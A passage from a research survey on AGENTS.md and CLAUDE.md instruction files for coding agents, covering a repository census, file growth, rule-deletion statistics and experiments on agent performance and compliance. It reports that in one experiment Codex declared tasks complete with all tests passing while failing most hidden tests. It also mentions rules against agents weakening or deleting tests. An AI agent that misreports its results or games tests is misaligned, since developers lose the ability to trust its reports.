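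Davis and colleagues looked for the same structures in accounts by six companies, including Spotify, Shopify and Cloudflare. They found that all six write down knowledge for agents, limit what agents can do and leave important decisions to people. The companies wrote the accounts themselves and included little about failures, and the researchers claim only that the pattern recurs.

### One engineer, who was also an author

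Davis built the system, chose which events to write down, helped interpret them and is an author of both papers. He recorded incidents that seemed important to him at the time, so his notes probably overrepresent failures that led to a satisfying solution. His co-authors reviewed the interpretation. The repository provides some independent evidence, such as the number of checks, but it can't show what he would have concluded from incidents he didn't record.

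He also had long experience in software engineering, used a single company's agents and had no team to coordinate. A beginner with the same subscriptions might not have recognised that the audit crew needed a catalogue. Nobody built a second version of DocAble with ordinary code review for comparison, so the claim that checks sustained its quality rests on the project continuing and people using it. The July paper does not report a defect rate. One user processed his whole course's slides with few concerns, while others found the documents that had lost their meaning.

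The $60,000 budget does not account for the harm Davis says he suffered from working this way. He used the tools obsessively, paid less attention to the people close to him and suffered physical strain from long sessions. Seven of the 88 field notes are about his own state of mind. He attributes the harm partly to the agents' speed, which makes it possible to keep up an extreme pace for longer than is healthy. Weber and colleagues also wondered how constantly switching between giving agents tasks and judging the results affects a developer's concentration, but had not measured it.

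## Instruction files in public repositories and why they grow

Davis's documentation for agents ran to 247,000 lines, far more than most projects have. In the October 2026 census mentioned at the start, Zarzycki checked every public GitHub repository that was written in one of thirteen programming languages, had recent activity, and had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like). Among repositories with an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder, the median length of the instructions was 818 words, about two pages. One in ten had fewer than 163 words, and one in ten had more than 3,010.

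Overall, 26.3% of repositories have such a file. The share rises with popularity, from 23.2% of repositories with fewer than 5,000 stars to 59.6% of the 89 with more than 100,000. It also varies by language, from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Projects about language models or agents make up 27.9% of those with a file but only 13.3% of comparable projects without one, so people who build AI tools wrote a sizable share of the files in the census.

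### What the files contain

Language models split the files into 341,852 statements, each containing one claim or instruction. In an average project, 53% of the statements are rules, 30% describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands and links. At least one rule appears in 98.2% of projects.

| Subject | Projects with at least one rule on it |
|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% |
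| Building and delivering the software | 72.6% |
| How the agent should work | 67.3% |
| Documentation | 61.7% |
| Testing | 60.2% |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% |
| Facts about the project | 54.3% |

Some of the narrower rules deal with failures that earlier sections described. About half the projects (49.7%) tell agents to verify their work before declaring it done. Of the files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% forbid agents from skipping, weakening or deleting tests.

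The subject labels, which Claude models assigned, are uncertain. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand before looking at the models' answers. The hand labels matched the models' on the broad subject in only 43% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, and on the narrower subject in 32% to 37%. The larger models agreed with each other much more closely, so comparing models would not have revealed the problem. With only one human reader, it is also unclear whether Zarzycki or the models were wrong. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. The division into rules and descriptions is more reliable, with 82% to 83% agreement once references are left out.

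Most projects (77.8%) forbid something, but prohibitions make up only 15.8% of an average project's directives (statements that tell an agent what it must, should or may do). Plain imperatives such as "Run the tests" are the most common kind. Projects give no reason for 74.0% of their directives, and only 10.8% of projects ever cite an incident or other evidence for a rule. An agent can set a timeout on every network call without knowing about the alert that led Lopopolo's team to require one, but the reason becomes important when somebody wants to delete the rule.

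### Rules on crediting the AI

Coding agents can add a line to the commit message naming themselves as co-author, and projects disagree about whether they should. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. For pull-request descriptions, requiring disclosure of AI use is more common than prohibiting it, at 5.7% versus 1.9%.

The two sets of rules come mostly from different projects, and the large majority of files have no rule on the matter. These numbers are therefore not evidence of a common policy of telling the reviewer about the AI but keeping it out of the permanent history. The variation is a nuisance for researchers, because two projects that use agents equally can leave very different traces.

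### Agents as editors of their own instructions

At OpenAI and in Vasilopoulos's project, agents wrote most of the guidance that later agents read. Agents also write some of the guidance in public repositories, though nobody knows exactly how often. Zarzycki counted a commit as AI-marked if its message or its author's e-mail address contained a coding agent's signature. Of the 106,279 commits that changed an instruction file, 24.5% were AI-marked, and 41.7% of projects had at least one such commit.

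The mark crediting an AI applies to the whole commit, so it can't show who wrote a particular sentence. A developer may dictate a rule word for word and have the agent save it, which produces a marked commit with human text. Another may ask a chatbot for a page of rules and paste them in by hand, which leaves no mark. Marks are also missing when a tool doesn't add them or a project forbids crediting the AI. Among projects with any marked commits in their recent history, 88.0% had marks from Claude, which probably reflects how consistently Claude marks commits as much as how popular it is.

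Several agents have a command, usually called /init, that inspects a repository and drafts an instruction file. In 15.8% of projects, the instructions still contain the opening line or headings typical of such a draft. A few software frameworks also insert text into these files. The development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, adds a warning to the model that the framework may have changed since the model's training data was collected.

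Of the projects, 81.8% had changed their instructions at least once after creating them, and those that started from a generated draft had done so about as often as the others. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues had earlier found that half of the AGENTS.md files in their sample had never changed.

### Growth, rewrites and regrowth

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed individual instructions through the commit histories of 1,867 repositories to show how all this editing changes the files, which a one-day census can't do. A program split each version of a file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes of wording. An instruction counted as removed if it had no match in the later version, and as new if it had no match in the earlier one. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes.

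The average file's instruction count grew by 226%, which would take a file from 20 instructions to about 65. But a minority of files account for most of this growth. The median file with more than one version grew by about 19%, and in 26.6% of repositories the number of instructions fell. At the end of its history, the median file had 39 instructions, and one in ten files had 131 or more.

Chakrabarti defines a large rewrite as a commit that removes at least three-quarters of the instructions from a file that holds at least five. These rewrites accounted for 67.2% of all instruction disappearances. A typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty. In other commits, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit.

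Some of these rewrites may be less drastic than they look. The study did not cover skill files, so a project that moved its rules into skills would probably appear to have deleted them. OpenAI's team would also have appeared to delete rules when it replaced its one large AGENTS.md with a map.

Instruction files keep growing after a rewrite, though more slowly in absolute terms. In 52 files with enough history before and after a rewrite, the median number of instructions rose by 2.8% per commit beforehand, fell by 73.1% in the rewrite, and then rose by 4.8% per commit. The later percentage is higher only because the file is so much smaller. In the ten commits before the rewrite, the median file gained instructions equal to about 21% of its size just before the rewrite. In the ten commits afterwards, it gained about 12% of that size. Under the broadest of the three definitions of a rewrite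 that Chakrabarti tried, even the percentage growth was no faster afterwards. Some of the new instructions restated earlier ones, and 60% of these restored something a rewrite had removed.

### Why removing a rule is harder than adding one

Adding a rule takes a minute and seems harmless. Removing one could bring back the failure it was meant to prevent, and anyone who doesn't know what that failure was has no quick way to find out.

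Trying the agent without the rule may not help either. Suppose a file contains the rules "Use the shared date function" and "Never format dates by hand". If the developer deletes only one, the other still keeps the dates correct, so each rule looks unnecessary. If the developer then deletes both, the Japanese customers' invoices go wrong again.

To be certain of finding the smallest set of rules that works, a maintainer would have to test every combination. A file with n rules has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 550 billion for the median file of 39 rules. If the file recorded that two rules were added because of the same invoice bug, the maintainer could see without testing that one of them can go.

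This overstates the difficulty, since nobody needs the smallest possible set. A developer could remove one rule, test the agent, leave the rule out if nothing broke, and then try the next. That takes 39 rounds of testing, and the second date rule would stay because the first was already gone. Delta debugging in the C compiler project worked similarly. The main difficulty is that each round is slow and unreliable. Agents don't always follow a rule even when it is present, and some rules matter only for a task that comes up twice a year.

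Chakrabarti argues that the files grow because people seldom write down why they added a rule and soon forget the reason, so nobody can safely delete it. Chakrabarti calls this "catastrophic remembering", by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones.

### The chance of deletion and the long-run formula

If the argument is right, the chance of deleting a rule should fall as the rule gets older. The measure for this is the deletion hazard, the probability that a rule which has survived so far will disappear at the next commit to the file. Chakrabarti excluded rewrites, since nobody judges rules one by one in a rewrite, and fitted the curve

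h(a) = s·e^(−ba)

where a is the rule's age in commits. In the theory, s is the probability that the rule is unnecessary and e^(−ba) the probability that somebody can still recover the reason for it. The fitted values are s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, so the hazard halves about every 3.1 commits. With these values, one can work out what happens to a typical rule.

| Commits since somebody added the rule | Chance of deletion at that commit | Rules still in the file |
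|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 75% |

The hazard falls so quickly that the share of surviving rules levels off at 74.5% instead of sinking towards zero. Call this share S. If a project adds A rules per commit, then after t commits the expected size of the file is approximately

E|D| ≈ A · S · t.

A project that adds 10 rules per commit would have 10 × 0.745 × 20 = 149 permanent rules after 20 commits and 298 after 40, since the formula assumes a constant growth rate.

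The formula counts only rules that nobody will ever delete. After 20 commits, the file would also contain about a dozen newer rules that will later be deleted, along with whatever survived from its first version. The formula also assumes that the project keeps adding rules at the same rate. Its most important omission is rewrites, which cause two-thirds of all rule disappearances, so it describes a file's growth only between rewrites. The idea that some rules are never deleted is also an extrapolation from mostly short histories.

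### Rival explanations

The formula would hold whatever made the hazard fall, so by itself it says nothing about forgetting. Chakrabarti compared that explanation with several others.

Older rules are less likely to be deleted than newer ones. If people deleted rules mainly because software changes had made them out of date, older rules would be more likely to be deleted. Staleness therefore can't be the main reason for deletions, although the files may still contain many stale rules that nobody has noticed.

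Limited maintenance effort probably plays some part in why rules accumulate. When a file doubles in size, deletions rise by only about 67%. If the amount of maintenance were fixed, deletions would not rise at all. But even among files of similar size, older rules were less likely to disappear.

The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that people may remove obviously bad rules within days. The remaining rules would then be the good ones, and the chance of a remaining rule being removed would fall even if nobody forgot anything. Chakrabarti rejects this explanation because a curve based on it fitted worse than a flat line. However, the fit depends heavily on the statistical method. With a second method, reported in the appendix, that curve explained 54% of the variation and the forgetting curve 66%, a much smaller difference. A further test allowed some files to have more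 fragile rules than others, but did not separate good rules from bad ones within the same file.

The person who wrote an instruction was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other people working on the file, which is further evidence for forgetting. Writers may remember why they added a rule, or just feel freer to remove their own work. Chakrabarti accepts that this part of the study shows only correlations and relies on an experiment for the causal claim.

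### An experiment with recorded reasons

Programmers leave comments in code to explain it to other programmers, and the comments don't affect how the code runs. Chakrabarti proposes similar comments for instruction files. Each rule would have a comment explaining why somebody added it, and the harness would remove the comments before the working agent reads the file.

Testing this requires knowing which rules a file should contain. The experiment used IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly three paragraphs. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and kept only a general description of the task. One model, the maintainer, had to rediscover the requirements by editing a list of instructions that a second model, the executor, followed.

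In each round, the executor wrote a response and a program checked it against two of the hidden requirements. Each round also had a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds. If a requirement failed, the maintainer received a vague complaint, for example that the word count was off, without the correct count. The maintainer then added or deleted instructions. Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it, a guess at the requirement, the guesses already ruled out and what would disprove the current guess. Later maintainers read these comments, but the executor never saw them. Both roles used Claude Haiku 4.5.

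Size is measured as the percentage by which a list exceeds the original list of requirements. If a task needs two instructions and the maintainers end up with six, the excess is 200%. After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the excess averaged 211.3% for lists without comments and 1.4% for lists with comments.

Both groups met only 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the commented lists did the same as the long lists. In a related run, the same model met 85.6% when given the original instructions. The commented lists were therefore about the right length but often contained the wrong rules. A project that adopted the method could expect a shorter file, which has some value, but this run gives no reason to expect better work from its agents.

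In a shorter control, run for 15 rounds on 64 tasks, one group of maintainers read comments that belonged to a different task. These comments contained no useful reasons, yet the group's rule lists stayed as small as possible, with an excess of −0.2% over the smallest set that worked. The excess was 12.7% for maintainers who read their own comments and 56.0% for those without comments. Reading almost any careful notes, even irrelevant ones, may make a model more reluctant to add rules.

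Lists maintained with the wrong comments did, however, meet 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements than those maintained with relevant comments. In the 51-round run, a fixed set of generic comments did not keep the lists short, leaving an excess of 147.9%. The runs differed in length and in the kind of irrelevant comment used, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in size comes from the reasons themselves.

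The comments lost almost all their benefit when maintainers wrote free notes on their strategy instead of filling in the fixed fields, so a project that simply adds "because" to its rules may gain little. Showing the comments to the executor also left the lists 28.5% too long, with no measurable gain in requirements met.

More capable models produced longer lists when they were the maintainers. Without comments, the excess was 68% for Haiku 4.5, 207% for Sonnet 5 and 572% for Opus 5. Comments reduced the excess for all three models. With Opus 5, they also raised the share of requirements met by about 8 percentage points, though the margin of error was nearly as large. Each comparison comes from a single run of 15 rounds. If the pattern holds for real projects, better models will not keep instruction files short unless told to.

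All these tasks needed only two or three instructions and never changed. The trial closest to a real project used 11 real instruction files that their owners had later rewritten. A model read each repository's history and reconstructed a reason for every instruction, and another model used those reasons to prune the file. Judges then scored how well an agent followed the rules the owners had kept in the rewritten file.

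| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the owners' rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the owners' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti describes this as a 17.7% improvement, but that figure is relative to the owners' rewrite. The pruned file scored only about two points higher than the original file, across 37 tasks. The two language models used as judges often disagreed about whether a rule applied to a task.

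Only 0.9% of the instructions in the 1,867 repositories contained a phrase signalling a reason, such as "because" or "so that". The census found reasons for 26% of directives, but it relied on a model's judgment and counted reasons however the writer phrased them. Owners were a third less likely to rewrite files that had ever contained such a phrase, after allowing for size and age. That fits the theory, although people who explain their rules may also be more careful about maintaining them.

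### Adding prohibitions after errors

Developers say they add instructions when something fails, as the experiment's maintainers did. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied rule files for Cursor, Windsurf and three other code editors built around AI. Of the 99 developers they surveyed, 77.78% reported changing rules mainly to correct the AI's errors. The developers typically added a new prohibition and left the existing rules unchanged.

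Cai and colleagues examined 1,540 changes to individual rules in the commit histories of 83 projects, and 296 of those changes were deletions. The most common reasons for the changes were new requirements (29.17%) and added background information (26.59%). Corrections of errors were less common than either.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The researchers could find a clear reason for only about a third of the changes, and a developer who adds "Do not edit generated files" after an agent has edited one may write only "update rules" in the commit message. But people remember annoying errors better than routine additions. The census also gives little support to the idea that errors drive most rule-writing. Zarzycki predicted that projects with a larger share of AI-marked commits would have more prohibitions, but found slightly fewer.

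Developers have some reason to think a new rule works. Cai and colleagues checked 160 added or modified rules against the project's files in up to five commits before and after each change. Average compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. But a developer who has just written a rule is likely to be cleaning up the code it covers too, so part of the increase would probably have happened without the rule.

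### Contradictory rules and other faults

If people respond to problems by adding rules and leave the old ones alone, some rules will eventually conflict. A file with 39 rules has 741 pairs that could contradict each other, and one with 131 has 8,515.

The configuration file of inkline, a library of web page components, has a conflict of this sort. One line gives the folder for components as packages/ui/components, but the instructions further down for creating a component give it as packages/components. An agent can't follow both, and different agents may choose different folders.

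dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, use this example in a catalogue of six common faults. They took the list from 14 articles of advice for developers, then looked for each fault in the instruction files of 100 popular repositories, collected in January 2026. A program counted lines and commits for two of the faults. For the other four, a language model flagged possible cases and one of the researchers checked them by hand.

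| Fault | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats rules that a lint check or formatter already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 | counted automatically |
| Includes instructions for rare tasks that belong in a skill | 35 | 29 |
| Contains contradictory rules | 28 | 16 |
| Has never changed since its creation | 24 | counted automatically |
| Refers to another document without explaining what it is for | 16 | 14 |

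Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one fault, but some faults are defined so broadly that this figure overstates the problem. A file of 205 lines counts as too long whatever it contains, because the limit is Anthropic's recommended length. A short, carefully handwritten file that never needed changing has the same fault as a forgotten generated draft.

Contradictions are harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, but they were also the hardest fault to detect. The model was wrong in 12 of the 28 cases it flagged, so a project that used such a tool would still need someone to check the results. The researchers did not measure how many contradictions the model missed. Of the 16 files with confirmed contradictions, 13 had 200 lines or more, compared with 42 of all 100 files. Longer files have more room for contradictions, which is a practical reason to keep them short.

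The most common fault, a rule that repeats what a formatter or other code check already enforces, is the easiest to repair. If a formatter sets the indentation, the project can delete its indentation rule without knowing who wrote it or why, because the check will still catch any mistake. The owners of one project in the sample, Google's toolkit for building agents in Python, later moved their whole style guide out of AGENTS.md and into a skill. Another project cut its file from 598 lines to 149, in a pull request that dos Santos and colleagues cite, on the grounds that models work better with files of 150 to 200 lines. The researchers did not test whether agents did better work after such repairs.

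## Experiments on whether instruction files help

An instruction file might help an agent solve tasks it would otherwise fail, or save time and money on tasks it would solve anyway. It might also make the agent follow rules that no test checks, such as the format of a commit message. Researchers tested all three effects in 2026 and got different results for each.

### Tasks solved

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, is the largest test of whether agents solve more tasks when they have an instruction file. The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of 300 real issues from popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so each agent generated one with its own recommended command. The researchers built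 the second set, which has 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had added a file. Agents attempted the tasks in the second set with no file, with a generated file and with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the changed code passed all its tests.

The combinations were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. On average, generated files lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new set. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three changes could easily be due to chance, with p-values of 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21.

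The developers' files beat the generated ones by roughly 4 points (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, since the other three comparisons were not significant, but it fits the study's other results on generated files. Files written by stronger models were no more reliable. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote the files for the two weaker models, results improved by 2 points on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3 on the new set.

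A smaller experiment with newer models also found no effect. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, three times per task under each of three conditions: no file, the full AGENTS.md from the start, or a set of topic pages the agent could open when needed.

| Condition | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
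|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The experiment used so few tasks that it could have missed a large effect. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few tests, to see what the agent had lacked. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead retried after a failure. Khatri attributes such failures to weak engineering skill, which no file could supply. But developers can write down a choice like this one, as Vasilopoulos did for his network messages. Khatri's examples therefore show only that these particular files lacked the necessary advice.

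### A file that made one agent worse

The newest test, in Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), used models from autumn 2026. Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file and had agents build features in small web applications, in three steps each. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 worked on 20 applications. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on 12 of them. Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests written from the task descriptions.

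Across the four agents, the share of hidden tests passed fell from 98.2% without the file to 90.9% with it. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex, which went from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three each changed by less than 2.5 points.

Two of Dhuri's rules conflicted on these tasks. One required agents to add idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request, so that a customer who clicks "pay" twice is charged once. The other required them to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks did not specify such keys. Three agents kept to the task, but Codex followed the rule about keys, which added a requirement that the hidden tests did not expect. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete with all tests passing but failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, as in many failed runs of Multi-step SWE.

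The size of the drop is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. The 11 steps come from four applications, later steps inherited the first mistake, and no run was repeated. The hidden tests also follow Dhuri's own reading of an ambiguous instruction. Because the agents passed 98% of the tests without a file, adding one could hardly have raised their scores. The experiment does show that a short, sensible-looking file can do serious damage with a current model, and that the damage can depend on the agent.

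### Time and cost

Agents in the Zurich experiment took more steps and cost more when they had an instruction file. On the 138 new tasks, the average cost per task was as follows:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
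| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Averaged over the four, generated files raised the cost by 23%, and the developers' files raised it by 19%. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files raised the cost by 20%.

The agents spent the extra money on work that the files encouraged. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools. GPT-5.2 also produced about a fifth more reasoning text. Agents with a file took just as many steps to reach the code that needed changing, even though most files included an overview of the repository. GPT-5.1 Mini took more steps, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already loaded it.

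Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite a month earlier in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median output fell from 2,925 tokens to 2,440. The agent read about as much text either way, so the median total token count barely changed. The average total fell by about 10%, mainly because a few runs that used very many tokens without the file used fewer with it.

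The model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both groups ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. The difference between human-written and generated files is also unlikely to explain it, because the cost rose with the developers' files too. The tasks differed more. Lulla and colleagues allowed at most 100 changed lines in five files, while the pull requests behind the Zurich tasks averaged 119 lines and ran up to nearly 2,000. Lulla and colleagues also kept only instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. They suspect that such descriptions save agents some exploration, but they did not examine the agents' behavior. The Zurich researchers examined it and saw no such saving.

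Chance may account for some of the rest. For GPT-5.2, Gloaguen and colleagues report 38 cents (±11) without a file and 54 cents (±23) with the developers' file. The evidence for an increase is strong across the four combinations together, but much weaker for this one, which most resembles the other experiment.

Khatri proposes another explanation, that the two groups happened to pick tasks at a difficulty where a file's effect could show, but for different agents. Of the 15 tasks both of Khatri's agents attempted, 6 were borderline for exactly one agent, which passed them on some runs and failed on others. The other agent always passed or always failed them, so those tasks could not show whether a file affected its success. This is a good reason to choose tasks separately for each agent, but it can't resolve the conflict over cost. The two groups' results don't conflict on tasks solved, because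 Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the code was correct. They checked 50 results by hand, only to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt.

Results from one of Khatri's repositories, a compiler called opshin, suggest that an instruction file can save time by warning the agent about slow tests. Opshin's AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per task. With the full AGENTS.md, it did so 2.44 times, and the average task took 34 minutes instead of 45. Codex showed no such change, and the comparison covers only five tasks. The effect is still plausible, because an agent can find the test command in the repository but has to run the tests to learn how slow they are.

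### Prohibitions and random rules

Even if instruction files have little effect on average, some of their rules may help while others do harm. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions were the only rules that improved an agent's results on their own. Unlike the Zurich researchers, Zhang and Wang's team found that sets of rules improved performance overall, but randomly selected rules helped as much as rules chosen by experts.

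The second result suggests that spending hours refining an AGENTS.md may add little. If a random selection of rules does as well, most of the improvement cannot come from how well the rules fit the project.

A random selection of rules will still include some general advice that many projects share, such as running the tests before finishing. A list of demands may also make a model work more carefully, whatever the demands are. That would fit the extra testing and reasoning in the Zurich experiment, and the fact that Chakrabarti's maintainers kept their lists short even when they read comments about a different task. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare random rules with an equally long text that contains no rules.

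Dhuri compared the rules file with a neutral file of the same length. Codex passed all the hidden tests with the neutral file, so its failures with the rules file came from the content of the rules rather than the extra text. Scores were already so high that the experiment cannot show whether neutral text would also help.

Prohibitions may do better because a capable model can usually fix a bug without further instructions. An instruction to do something more gives it extra work that can go wrong, as the idempotency keys did. A prohibition such as "Do not change unrelated code" removes some of the ways to break a test that passed before. This is only a plausible explanation, and it applies to benchmarks where passing tests is all that counts. A project still needs to tell agents which folder its database migrations belong in, information that a random rule won't provide and most benchmark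 tasks don't require.

Rules can change code substantially in ways a pass rate doesn't capture. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a set of rules found by automatic search cut the average length of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 40 programming tasks from 1,041 characters to 454. The rules on the form of the output had the largest effect. Removing the rules on how to work, such as how to budget effort, made the code very slightly shorter.

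### Whether agents follow the file

Gloaguen and colleagues do not think their files failed to help because agents ignored them. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Tools specific to one repository showed the same pattern. Agents clearly paid attention to the files, though the difference probably overstates the effect of the instruction, since projects whose files mention a tool are also the ones set up to use it.

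Compliance with rules is hard to measure because an agent may follow a rule it hasn't read. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark, therefore labels each rule by whether it matches what agents do unprompted, conflicts with it, or does neither.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided the problem by testing a rule no agent would follow by accident. The CLAUDE.md told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". In sessions without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. McMillan then varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding comments inside functions. The experiment had 1,650 sessions, most of them with Sonnet 4.6.

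| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file | 60.0% at 25 lines, 65.2% at 100, 67.7% at 250, 64.0% at 500 |
| Position in a 250-line file | 67.7% at the top, 64.0% in the middle, 61.8% at the bottom |
| Number of files | 67.7% with one, 68.2% with two, 61.7% with four |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | 63.7% without it, 64.1% with it |

None of the differences was statistically significant. There is fairly strong evidence that length and contradictions have no effect. For position and number of files, the experiment rules out only effects larger than about 6 points.

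The task mattered much more. Agents added the comment to 84.4% of functions when they built a button and to 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to decline during a session, with the odds falling by an average of 5.6% for each further function. At that rate, an agent that complies 75% of the time on its first function does so about 63% of the time on its eleventh. The actual decline was uneven, steep in one task and absent in another. McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data, so the test needs to be repeated. A later section describes agents that lost much more important constraints in the middle of a session.

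With the same setup, Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions. Opus 4.7 complied in 82.0%, counting only the cases where it wrote code, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code, which may explain the higher rate. No model came close to perfect compliance, although the rule takes only a few keystrokes to follow.

McMillan's result on length comes from testing one simple rule surrounded by other text, which may explain why it seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines and with two benchmarks McMillan cites, LIFBench and LongGenBench. In those benchmarks, models follow instructions less well as the text gets longer and the instructions more complex. A project needs agents to follow all the rules that apply, and small failure rates add up across rules as they did across the steps in Multi-step SWE. An agent that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently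 of the others, would follow all 39 rules in Chakrabarti's median file in only 68% of its changes. The real decline would be slower because not every rule applies to every change.

Shortening a long file can therefore be worthwhile even if its length doesn't make an agent forget a particular line. Contradictions may also still be harmful, despite McMillan's result. In McMillan's experiment, the contradictory rules were in different files and concerned only a comment, while Dhuri's were in the same file and affected how the program worked.

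### Compiling the file into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) reads an instruction file and generates a program to check each rule it can. This automates the approach that the projects in earlier sections had reached through experience.

Suppose the file contains "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". A language model first uses the headings to rewrite the line as a complete rule that applies only to backend tests. The second step is to choose the kind of check the rule needs. Rules about commands become small programs that intercept the command before it runs. If the project forbids "npm run compile", the attempt fails and the agent gets a message with the rule and what to do instead. Rules about style become searches for patterns in the code, and rules about architecture become checks on which parts of the program depend on which. When a rule requires judgment, a language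 model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

Sharma tested this on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-5.2 running in the agent OpenCode. The projects had no instruction files, so a language model wrote them from the contribution guides, lint settings and test configurations. One group of agents received only the instruction file. A second also got comments from Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a critic, and a third got the file and the results of ContextCov's checks. The second and third groups had up to five rounds to correct their work.

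| Feedback to the agent | Changes with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from a model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% is partly a result of the experiment's design, which used the same checks to guide the agent and to grade it. When people examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code, they found that about one in six was a false alarm. An agent that changes its code in response to a false alarm gets a better score without following the project's rules any better.

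The poor result for the critic is harder to trust. Sharma's table gives the same figures, 151 clean changes out of 300 and 1.01 violations per change, whether the checks or the critic did the grading. Two graders are unlikely to match exactly, so the paper may have mixed up two measures. The experiment also had no group without an instruction file, so it is unclear how many of the rules GPT-5.2 would have followed anyway.

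The number of tasks solved is better evidence, since the benchmark's own tests determined it. Agents with the checks solved 172 tasks, compared with 159 for those with only the file (p = 0.031). Extra rounds alone probably don't explain the difference, because agents with a critic also had extra rounds and solved 157. The checks added about a minute and a half to the average task. They didn't help everywhere, but reduced the number solved from three to none on the six tasks from the lint tool pylint.

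Many rules cannot become checks of this kind. *TellOnce* (2026), which describes a system that turns a developer's corrections into lasting rules, tried to create checks for 31 rules. For 19 of them, the system could not reliably detect a violation from what it could observe when the agent acted. Of the other 12, 8 ended up with a check that passed every validation case. The system also became less accurate as its collection grew from 47 rules to 497. Its recall (the share of relevant cases it picked out) fell from 93.3% to 80.0%, and its precision (the share of its picks that were right) fell from 84.8% to 70.2%.

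### What short tasks leave out

Most of these experiments judge a file by whether one small change passes its tests, so an agent can get full marks while ignoring the many rules that don't affect the tests. For example, in Zarzycki's census, 36.7% of the files with rules on commit messages require a particular format, and 27.2% of those with rules on pull-request descriptions require a test plan.

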